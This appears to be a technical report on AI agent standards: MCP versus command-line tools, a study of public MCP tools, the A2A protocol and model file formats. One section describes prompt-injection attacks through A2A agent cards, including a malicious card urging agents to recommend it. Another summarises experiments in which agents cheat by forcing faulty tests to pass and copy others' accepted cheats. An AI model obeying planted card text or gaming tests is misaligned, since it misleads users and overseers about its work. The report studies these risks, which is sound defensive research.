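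The scaffolding made a larger and more consistent difference. The median completed job took 14,660 tokens with pi and 288,808 with qwen-code, about 20 times as many. Even without MCP, using only the command line, Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as pi. Qwen3.6 27B, a model small enough to run on a single workstation, used 17,416 tokens to finish the job in Tau and 2.4 million in Codex with the MCP server.

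Success rates were the same for both interfaces. Among the five scaffoldings that supported both, 16 of 19 runs succeeded with each interface, as did 25 of 29 in a later set of repeats.

One scaffolding, Hermes, had a form of tool search, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the scaffoldings that sent all 44 tool descriptions every time. This is consistent with saving tokens by sending fewer descriptions, but Hermes also used fairly few tokens without MCP, so the way it handles descriptions may explain only part of the difference.

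In an earlier trial, the researchers connected the MCP server in 21 runs but left other routes to GitHub open. The agents used the MCP tools alone in only six runs. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference, so for the main experiment the researchers removed the login details that the other routes needed. If researchers connect a server without checking whether the agent uses it, their results may not measure the server's effect.

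The main limitation is that Alier Forment and colleagues tested only one job, on a service with an excellent command-line program. They expect MCP to do better where no such program exists.

### What the standard itself adds

None of the five experiments compares MCP with private connectors that offer the same tools under the same names and descriptions. There is reason to expect a single agent to perform the same with either, because MCP's own messages never reach the model, so its prompt would be identical.

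A shared protocol should therefore affect what agents can do mostly through which tools exist and how easily an agent can connect to them. *OSWorld-MCP* shows how much a good set of tools can add, while agents in the ServiceNow study could do little with a poor set. Neither study measures how many of those tools would exist without MCP, and experiments on agents can't settle that because it depends on what developers build.

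### MCP or the command line?

Programmers have argued since 2025 about whether agents should use MCP servers or command-line programs. Zechner (2025) wrote that many MCP servers could have been command-line calls. GitHub's server, for instance, repeats much of what its command-line program already does. In February 2026 the programmer Eric Holmes went further and declared MCP dead in a post quoted in Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026). He argued that models are very good at using the command line because they have trained on millions of manual pages, forum answers and scripts.

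Alier Forment and colleagues describe a similar argument from Peter Steinberger, the developer of the agent OpenClaw, that models have had less practice with tool descriptions because they are a recent convention. If that is right, small models should struggle most with MCP. But the small Qwen model in the GitHub experiment completed the job in all five scaffoldings with MCP, and its only two failures came with the command line. These are only a few runs on one task, but they don't support the idea that small models find MCP harder.

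Critics also object to MCP's token use. In the practitioners' reports that Alier Forment and colleagues reviewed, MCP used about 3 to 35 times as many tokens as the command line. The researchers' own ratios suggest that these figures vary so widely because people tested different agents. Someone who tested only Codex could find that MCP uses far more tokens, while someone who tested only Claude Code could find that it uses fewer.

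MCP's defenders reply that the comparison usually favours command-line programs that models already know. *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (chrlschn.dev, 2026) points out that a model has to read instructions for a company's custom command-line program, just as it does for an MCP server. A custom program therefore has no training advantage over MCP, and it lacks the structure that MCP gives to a tool's inputs.

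Whether a shared protocol helps also depends on where the agent runs. Haldar says in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* that command-line programs work especially well for personal agents on the user's own machine, where the user has already signed in to everything. An assistant inside a web app has no such machine unless its maker provides one, and it would still need permission to use each account. A remote MCP server can handle both problems if the service's owner has set one up.

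Enterprise Aligned AI's *MCP is the Fastest-Growing Protocol in AI History* (2026) answered Holmes with figures on MCP's growth. They show that his obituary for MCP was premature, but not that agents work better with it. Nick Cooper of OpenAI favored having both MCP and command-line tools. "You clearly want both," he said in a talk reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*. The foundation hosts MCP, so it has an interest in that answer, but the experiments mostly support his view. An MCP server for GitHub adds little to what a coding agent can already do on a programmer's laptop. But if a service has no command-line program and no public API, an MCP server may be the only alternative to clicking through its website.

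### Do stronger models need standards less?

A model that can work out how to use a service might have little need for ready-made tools. In the most direct test, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models with ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, and then with almost nothing but the command line. The models were given 500 real software bugs to fix and 89 jobs to do in a terminal.

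| Model | Bugs fixed: with tools → command line only | Terminal jobs: with tools → command line only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B) | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the results match the hypothesis. The smallest model depended on the tools, while the largest did slightly better without them and cost 53% less on the bugs and 30% less on the terminal jobs. Its gain on the terminal jobs was only five tasks, which could be chance.

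The smallest model failed because it kept calling tools that were no longer there, and 66% of its terminal runs ended that way. Fan and colleagues conclude that it had learned those calls in training and couldn't translate them into commands. This counts against the argument that models know the command line best, at least for small models.

Mistral's model is an exception to the pattern. It fixed more bugs than the largest Nemotron when it had tools, but its score fell 23 points without them. Nearly a third of its command-line runs on the bugs ended before it edited any files. How a company trained a model, and on what kind of work, may matter as much as the model's general strength.

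The ServiceNow study partly supports this. Bechard and colleagues also tested two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. The terminal still beat MCP tools by about 23 points with each, but its lead was 40 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so ready-made tools were relatively more useful to the weaker models.

Studies disagree about whether other kinds of help benefit weaker or stronger models more. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that extra scaffolding helped a weaker model on every test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but made a stronger model worse at tasks it already handled well. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), which tested agents that diagnose system failures, tools that did part of the analysis improved the strongest model's accuracy in naming the type of failure by 23.0 points and the weakest model's by 4.3. When the researchers added tools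 that did even more of the analysis, the weakest model got 13.9 points worse at locating the fault, while the other three models improved.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a very small scaffold that solves about 74% of the same 500 bugs, but it treats the idea that strong models need less scaffolding as a hypothesis still to be tested.

Strong models can also be poor at choosing from a large catalogue. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as the available tools change, GPT-5.5 selected 90% of the tools relevant to its tasks, but only about 20% of the tools it selected were relevant. Models did better when the researchers removed tools from unrelated fields.

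None of the five main experiments includes a model released after August 2026. The newest models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, appear only in the GitHub study, which ran most of its set-ups with them once. Better models may well make presentation less important, since a model that can use either format gains less from being given the right one. But they would still need access. Even if a model can write its own request to a calendar service, the service has to accept requests from programs and let the agent into the user's account.

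## Which abilities spread fastest through shared tools?

Many MCP servers are public, so researchers can count the tools that developers write and estimate which ones people install. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this for 177,436 tools released between November 2024, when MCP launched, and February 2026. Software tools dominated, and tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from about a quarter of use to about two thirds. It is harder to establish whether MCP caused either pattern.

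### How the study sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of interest, then added servers from a directory called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates, projects without a star, pages that only described MCP, and servers with no clear list of tools, which left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 "potential servers", which probably includes many entries of the kinds Stein removed.

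A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three kinds:

- **Perception** tools read data, for example by searching a calendar.
- **Reasoning** tools analyse or plan, for example by working out which hour suits the most people.
- **Action** tools change something outside the model, for example by moving the meeting.

It also separated narrow tools, which work in one limited environment such as a calendar service, from general-purpose tools, such as a browser that can open any website. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning also sorted samples. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on the three kinds, but only 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose.

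To match tools to occupations, the study used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks jobs down into 18,796 tasks. These are too many for one prompt, so the model picked one of 12 broad areas of work, then one of the groups within it (400 across all areas), then a single task. The last two steps were less reliable, so the main results use the broad areas. O\*NET also records workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Stein used these answers to rate the stakes of the occupation each tool supports.

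Use is the weakest measurement. It is based on downloads from NPM and PyPI, two sites where programmers get software packages, and covers only 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, so downloading a server with eight action tools and two perception tools counts as eight uses of action tools and two uses of perception tools, even if the agent only uses the perception tools.

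### What developers published and what people installed

Tools for software and IT made up 67% of the catalogue, and servers for that work received 90% of downloads. Finance, business management and customer service came next, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Education, health care and logistics each had about 1% of tools.

| | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
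| Downloads per month | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads of companies' official servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Action tools made up only 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads, so their share of downloads reflects what people chose to install more than what developers wrote. Tools for particular programs drove the early growth. Later, most of it came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Action tools accounted for 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. An agent with a browser can change anything in the accounts where its user is logged in, while a calendar server limits it to changing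 calendars.

The size of the shift is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study with a dashboard of monthly installs, gives the starting share as 24%. Downloads were so few in the first months that one popular server could have changed the percentages substantially. For every server created before October 2025, the study uses the tool list from 1 October 2025. A server that could only read files in January and gained an editing tool in June therefore counts as having that tool from January, which may make the early action share too high and the rise too small.

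Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as running computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to handle the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception, with more action tools in its high-stakes occupations than the curve fitted across all occupations predicts. However, the curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so it is a poor guide to how many tools finance should have.

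In the year to October 2025, about half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States and about a fifth from Western Europe. China accounted for about 5%, or 11% if servers without action tools are included. These figures cover only PyPI, which has mostly Western users. They are also based on the internet address of the computer that fetched the package, which may be in a data centre far from the user.

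The figures on AI help are based on traces left in each project's first month, such as the credit line that some coding agents add to their work. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector flagged the documentation of 85 as AI-written, but the study's method had caught only 24 of those, so the true level of AI help is probably higher than 62%. The growth may be overstated, however, because programmers who switch from copying code out of a chat window, which leaves no trace, to using a coding agent usually start leaving one.

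The catalogue of tools has kept growing. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* that the security company Island had scanned 475,865 tools, 2.7 times as many as were counted in February. However, the two counts used different methods, and neither measures how often agents call the tools.

### The calendar server that came first

On 5 December 2024, within weeks of MCP's launch, a programmer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar connection to Claude's app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Anyone whose agent supported MCP could have connected it to Google Calendar about four months before Claude's app offered this and eight months before ChatGPT did.

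The programmer did not need permission from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to offer the tool to other people's agents. But Stein uses the calendar as an example and does not count the unofficial servers that no large company followed with its own version. A fair estimate of how far hobbyists are ahead of large companies would have to include those servers.

The example also shows a gap in the download data. People turn on the official connections inside the app without installing a package, so download counts miss their use. But a programmer who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine every day may add a download each time. The data therefore probably understates how common ordinary office work, such as moving Thursday's budget meeting, is among agents.

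### Did the protocol cause the pattern?

If MCP determines which abilities spread, agents that use it should do a different mix of work from other AI systems. The figures Stein collected allow a rough comparison based on the share of activity in computing and mathematical occupations.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Computing share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of MCP tools | Nov 2024 – Feb 2026 | 92% |
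| Published MCP tools | Nov 2024 – Feb 2026 | 66% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models | May – Nov 2025 | 58% |
| Requests from other programs to Claude | Nov 2025 | 52% |
| Conversations in Claude's app | Nov 2025 | 36% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | Jul – Oct 2025 | 30% |

Computing has a large share in every row, including the conversations in Claude's app. Most of those probably need no MCP server, so computing's lead does not depend on the protocol. Models are good at code, and programmers can quickly check whether the code works. Programmers also write most of the tools and tend to start with their own problems. Even in finance, software engineering is the most mature use of AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

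MCP might still explain why computing's share is so much higher in the first row. But part of that gap comes from counting package installs, since the people who install packages are mostly developers. On Smithery, which also records the use of remote servers, software's share was about 80%, compared with 90% on NPM and PyPI. The other rows also include some MCP use, because some of the programs that send requests to Claude are agents with MCP servers.

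The rise of action tools could also be explained by model improvements during those 16 months, since a browser tool is hardly worth installing until a model can use it well. Jia and colleagues could separate the effect of tools from that of the model by running the same model with and without tools, but download figures combine the two effects.

A few servers account for much of the use. The 13 most popular on NPM received 79% of the downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI received 43%. Most published tools are therefore weak evidence of what agents do, and misclassifying one or two of the most popular servers could change the headline percentages.

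Popular browser tools such as Playwright can spread abilities that nobody has packaged as a server. For example, an agent with Playwright can book a meeting room on a website that has no MCP server. But Playwright itself reached many different agents as an MCP server, so these abilities still spread partly through the shared standard.

### A comparison that would isolate the protocol

A better test would compare products that run the same model over the same months. Suppose two office assistants share a model, and only one adds MCP in March. By September, the share of jobs that involve changing a calendar has risen from 2% to 10% in the assistant with MCP and from 2% to 7% in the other. Better models and rising demand would affect both, so they could explain five points of the increase in the assistant with MCP. The remaining three points would be an estimate of MCP's effect.

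That estimate would be too high if the first company added MCP because its customers were already asking for more connections. A company could avoid this bias by opening its MCP directory to a random half of its customers and letting the rest keep their private connectors for six months. If MCP shapes the mix of abilities, the extra growth should be greatest for services that already have APIs, since those are the easiest to build MCP servers for. The analysis would need records of tool calls, which the companies that run agents rarely publish.

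The effect could shrink over time, since coding agents can write private connectors as well as MCP servers. Stein notes that if agents can build reliable tools when they need them, there might be fewer public tools to count, even as the agents' abilities grow.

### An early warning for financial authorities

Weak evidence about causes can still help spot a trend early. In 2025 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, began working with the AI Security Institute to understand how AI agents might threaten financial stability. One fear is that many agents could react to the same news in the same way, for example by withdrawing money from a bank all at once. *Financial Stability in Focus*, a Bank of England publication, lists the sources the Bank planned to use to monitor AI, including a survey of firms, a forum of experts and information from its supervisors. The survey gives details about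 particular firms but runs only every two years.

Data on published tools can reveal a new ability before a company announces it. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official version followed in April, but the company didn't announce a wallet for agents on its website until the middle of the year. In a trial that tracked payment tools, a language model read each server's description and placed it on a five-level scale: unrelated to payments, showing payment records, creating payment requests, paying through a company such as PayPal, and paying directly, for instance from a cryptocurrency wallet. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse. Stein proposes that authorities use such data to decide whom to interview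 and what usage data to request.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, roughly keeping pace with the whole catalogue of tools, which grew 36-fold over the same period. A regulator who watched only the count would see alarming growth in almost any kind of tool, so the share of the catalogue is a better signal.

Later evidence from finance shows that use of agents lags far behind the available tools. In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that endangered the financial system, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wanted more work on agents in payments and markets (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). At the end of June, she said that shoppers and merchants were mainly using agents for recommendations, while people still made the payments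 (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

The Bank's next survey, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, came out in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as trading or starting payments within the following year. Official calendar connections arrived within months of the first unofficial server. But 21 months after payment servers were first counted, few regulated firms planned to let agents make payments.

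The signal may still be real. The survey covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, so it would miss a programmer whose agent spends from a private cryptocurrency wallet. In November the Financial Policy Committee also warned that autonomous AI in payments and trading could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). To find out whether the tools move much money, the Bank would need to know what share of transactions agents make, which Stein recommends tracking.

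Browser tools make the monitoring harder, because an agent that pays through a shop's ordinary checkout page needs no payment server. Stein suggests also tracking skills, which are published instructions for doing a particular job with the tools an agent has. A skill for paying invoices would reveal a purpose that a general browser tool does not.

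## How do agents from different makers work together?

An agent can use an MCP tool to move a budget meeting from Thursday to Friday because its user controls the calendar. But one invitee works for a supplier that won't open its staff's calendars to another company's agent. The supplier runs its own scheduling agent, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets the first agent give it the task of finding an hour on Friday when the invitee is free.

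An MCP server describes the exact inputs of each tool, but the supplier's agent keeps its tools, model and plans hidden. Xiong and colleagues point out that hiding these details suits companies that want to cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but makes it harder to find errors, check the work and decide who is liable.

### One task from start to finish

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains the A2A protocol through four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact (A2A's name for a result).

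The agent card is a file that describes an agent and how to reach it. The client normally fetches it from a fixed address on the supplier's website, ending in `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A2A has no standard directory of agents, so the client must already know the supplier's web domain or use a catalogue that somebody else has built. A card with the eight compulsory fields might look like this:

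```json
{
  "name": "Northfield scheduling agent",
  "description": "Arranges meetings with Northfield staff",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "url": "https://agents.northfield.example/a2a",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
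  "skills": [{
    "id": "find_time",
    "name": "Find a meeting time",
    "description": "Finds free times for a member of staff",
    "tags": ["calendar"],
    "examples": ["When is Ana Ruiz free on Friday?"]
  }]
}
```

`supportedInterfaces` lists the agent's addresses and message formats in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it can handle. `capabilities` shows which kinds of progress updates the agent can send. The client's model uses `skills` to decide whether the agent suits the job.

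The client then sends a message asking for an hour on Friday when Ana Ruiz can join a budget meeting. The supplier's agent can answer a simple question at once with a message of its own. For a longer job it creates a task, with an identifier that the client uses to follow the work. A task can be in any of these states:

| State | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has the request but has not started |
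| Working | It is checking Ana's calendar |
| Input required | It asks whether a video call would do |
| Authorisation required | It needs someone's approval to move another of Ana's meetings |
| Completed | It has found a free hour |
| Failed | The supplier's calendar system is down |
| Cancelled | The client has withdrawn the request |
| Rejected | The agent refuses to share Ana's free times with this company |

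The task pauses when it needs input or authorisation, and the last four states are final. The client can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier's agent a web address to send them to. The last method suits jobs that take hours, because neither side has to stay connected.

The result arrives as an artifact, which can contain text, a file, a link or structured data. Here the first agent reads that Ana is free on Friday at 10:00 and moves the meeting through its own calendar tool.

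### What A2A leaves out

Researchers tried to give agents a common language in the 1990s. The two best-known attempts, KQML and FIPA-ACL, sorted messages into types such as telling, asking and requesting, and defined each type by the sender's beliefs and intentions. In FIPA-ACL, an agent that sends an "inform" message must believe the statement, intend the receiver to believe it, and not think the receiver already knows whether it is true.

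But a receiver sees only the message, so a buyer could not test whether another company's agent followed the standard. If the supplier's agent reported that Ana was free without believing it, the agent would break the standard, but nobody outside the supplier could detect this.

The old languages also relied on ontologies, which are fixed vocabularies with agreed meanings. Both companies' agents would have needed the same definition of "free", for example. According to *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), this is why the languages were hard to scale and adapt in open or fast-changing settings. Two companies that had never dealt with each other would have had to agree on a vocabulary before their agents could exchange anything useful.

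A2A standardises what both agents can observe, such as the state of a task or the arrival of a result, and has no rules about what they believe. It also needs no shared ontology, because language models can read ordinary descriptions. But Ghumare notes that A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so a model or a programmer has to work out which agent fits which job. "Completed" means only that the supplier's agent has declared the task finished. For example, the agent may have arranged a meeting for 10:00 when Ana is busy. Because A2A promises less than the standards of the 1990s, it avoids their verification problem, but the client still has to check the answer.

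### Supporters and users

A2A had an early rival in the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which IBM Research launched for its BeeAI platform in March 2025, a month before Google released A2A, according to Blair and Segal (2025) in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) describes agents finding each other through a central registry in ACP and through cards in A2A. IBM gave ACP to the Linux Foundation in March, and Google gave A2A to the foundation in June. The two projects merged under A2A's name in August, and the ACP team began to wind down its protocol.

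Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable version, followed in March 2026. It changed the message format, so programs written for the previous version could not read the new messages, although an agent can offer both versions on its card. The JavaScript library for version 1.0 came out four months later. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the AAIF.

Announced support for A2A grew quickly, from more than 50 organisations at its launch to more than 100 by June 2025, when *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) announced the transfer. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the number at over 150. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put it at "over 100". Neither count shows how many of these organisations have agents that exchange tasks.

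Some companies use the A2A protocol in products. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses it to hand jobs to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants so that the assistants can start messages and calls. The Agentic AI Foundation, which reports these cases, does not say how many tasks or users are involved.

The best measurement of public agent cards is in *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), which checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The count misses agents that companies use internally and probably most of those inside phone apps. It also leaves out cards without all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude agents that had not yet upgraded.

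Other files meant to help agents find services are rare too. When Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out types of site agents would not need, fewer than 15 had either of two such files, one of them for MCP servers (Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). The low count for A2A suggests that few agents find unfamiliar agents on the open web, and that most A2A traffic runs between partners who already know each other. Since the other files are also rare, it does not necessarily mean that companies have rejected A2A.

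### Attacks through agent cards

A card's text can enter the client's model before the client exchanges any messages with the agent, so an attacker may be able to influence which agent gets the job. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten kinds of attack, in which an attacker tries to get an agent selected unfairly, misrepresent what it does or hide harmful text from security checks. Ghumare adds the case of an attacker who impersonates a trusted agent by copying its card and changing only the address.

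Two reviewers read the 310 public cards and judged 282 to be benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included a message to other agents that Einstein, the cryptocurrency agent it described, "should be the top recommendation". The reviewers judged only the cards' text, so an agent with a harmless card could still behave badly.

A2A lets a supplier sign its card with a secret key, and the client can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the card since. Signing is optional, as it was in ACP according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025). Even when the signature is valid, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that owns the key, because a dishonest supplier can sign a card full of false claims.

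A client could use a separate language model to screen each card. Among the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129 benign cards, nearly half. Nine models' detection rates on 260 artificial cards containing attacks ranged from 26% to 92%. Two companies following the same screening rule could therefore get very different protection if they chose different models.

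### Does the choice of protocol affect performance?

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared A2A and ACP with two smaller protocols, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. The researchers kept the model, prompts and division of work the same and changed only the protocol. In one test, a team of agents answered questions about documents. In another, four agents worked through a queue of 1,000 requests. In a third, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and restarted them later.

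| Protocol | Document tasks completed (average) | Mean time per request | Rate of finding answers after a crash, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 9.70 s | 98.9% |
| ACP | 5.25 | 9.66 s | 92.4% |
| ANP | 7.28 | 11.36 s | 87.0% |
| Agora | 6.27 | 13.14 s | 81.3% |

A2A did best on the document tasks and after crashes, and its speed in the queue was statistically indistinguishable from ACP's. ANP and Agora had stronger built-in security, including protection against eavesdropping that A2A and ACP lacked.

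The crash results are less dramatic than they look. Agents found answers to only about 15% of questions even before a crash, and Du and colleagues treat this rate as a rough sign that messages still got through, not as a measure of accuracy. All four systems recovered in about eight seconds. The main results for the document tasks are averages without a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of A2A's lead was due to chance.

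The cause of the speed differences is also uncertain. Putting a message into the right format and reading it back took at most 34 milliseconds, even with 32 agents, so doing this for one message can't explain a gap of 3.5 seconds. The gap more likely comes from how each protocol's software handles connections, queues and retries.

Sinha and colleagues compared A2A with NLIP, the agent standard from Ecma International, and found that speed depended heavily on the software used to implement the standard. Their agents picked Reddit forums that matched a spoken question and then searched them. On one computer, the whole job took 778 milliseconds with NLIP and 859 with A2A's official library. The difference was small because the language model took most of the time in both cases. Passing the chosen forums to the search agent needed no language model and took 8 milliseconds with NLIP, 66 with the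 official A2A library and 32 with another A2A library. Nearly all of the official library's delay came from setting up a new connection each time. When the researchers had it reuse connections, it matched NLIP in a larger test on the fastest computer but remained slower on an older one. They tested a version of the library from before A2A 1.0, so the current gap may be different.

A direct comparison of MCP and A2A is hard to interpret because they do different jobs. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compares two systems that answered questions about open-source software projects. In one, a single agent used four MCP servers. In the other, a coordinator used A2A to divide the work among four specialist agents. On simple questions, the single agent was faster, taking 8.9 seconds while the specialists took 19.8. On complex comparisons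 of several projects, the specialists took 45.1 seconds while the single agent took 51.8, and they cost 39% less. The single agent had to keep every result in its own input, while each specialist read only its own part.

The saving came from dividing the work among agents, which a programmer can also do with private messages between them. All the agents also ran on one machine, so the times measured for A2A do not include delays between companies' networks. A2A's advantage is that it can reach agents somebody else built, and these experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit from A2A itself when one maker built all the agents.

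### Does connecting agents add risk?

Connected agents can pass on bad behavior as well as useful work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents shared files and a chat rather than using A2A.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass that test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

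Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Being in a team had almost no effect on cheating when agents had nothing to copy. When the shared file was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. In one experiment, though, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone's code. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone also cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that sentence.

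In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. One likely reason is that the agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that legitimate code could not. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the shared file would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not show whether the system had accepted a cheat, compared with 82% if the file marked it as accepted.

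Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, no agent copied the cheater, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

How agents responded to an accepted cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models may rank differently elsewhere.

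Keeping agents in separate conversations may limit the spread of cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. Handing over a task through A2A is more like passing on notes, because the receiving agent sees only what the client sends. But the client can send code, so a coordinator that passes one agent's accepted cheat to the next would recreate the conditions in which cheating spread most.

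Keeping agents off A2A would not remove the risk, since cheating spread in Vaid's experiments through an ordinary shared file.

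## How do file formats affect who can run a model?

MCP and A2A connect an agent to other programs, but somebody also has to run the agent's model. Most companies pay a provider to do it. The company in the meeting example runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so it needs a model file that those computers can load.

### What a model file holds

A model file consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training produced. Developers store them in tensors, which are grids of numbers with a name and a shape. To run the model, a program also needs instructions for which calculations to do with the tensors and rules for splitting text into tokens. It needs a chat template too, a short program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads. File formats differ in how much of this they include.

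| Format | What it stores | Who made it | What reads it | Problem it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python data, including parameters | Python's developers | Python programs, including PyTorch | Saving a model without designing a format for it |
| ONNX | Parameters and the calculations to do with them | Microsoft and Facebook, 2017 | ONNX Runtime and many chip makers' tools | Moving models between toolkits |
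| safetensors | Parameters, with their names and shapes | Hugging Face | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and others | Loading a model without running hidden code |
| GGUF | Parameters (usually compressed), settings, token list and chat template | The llama.cpp project, 2023 | llama.cpp and apps built on it | Running a model on an ordinary computer from one file |

Pickle is the default format for parameters in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share open-weight models, designed safetensors to replace pickle.

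ONNX describes a model's calculations as a series of standard operations, so a program can run the model without containing code for that design. Safetensors and GGUF files don't describe the calculations, so the program that loads them needs its own code for the model's design. If a new model has an unusual design, nobody can run it in llama.cpp, which loads GGUF files, until a programmer adds support for it.

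### Fitting 70 billion parameters into 39 GB

Suppose the company chooses a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter, so the parameters take up 70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 140 GB. At 4.5 bits each, they take up about 39 GB.

Few office computers have 140 GB of memory, but a desktop with 64 GB can hold the smaller version. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is processing, which for an agent includes its tool descriptions.

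The saving comes from quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of levels. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains the methods GGUF offers. One of the simplest, Q4_0, divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and chooses a scale for each block. It stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes four bits. If the scale is 0.01, the program stores a parameter of 0.034 as 3 and reads it back as 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The scale takes 16 bits, so a block needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per parameter.

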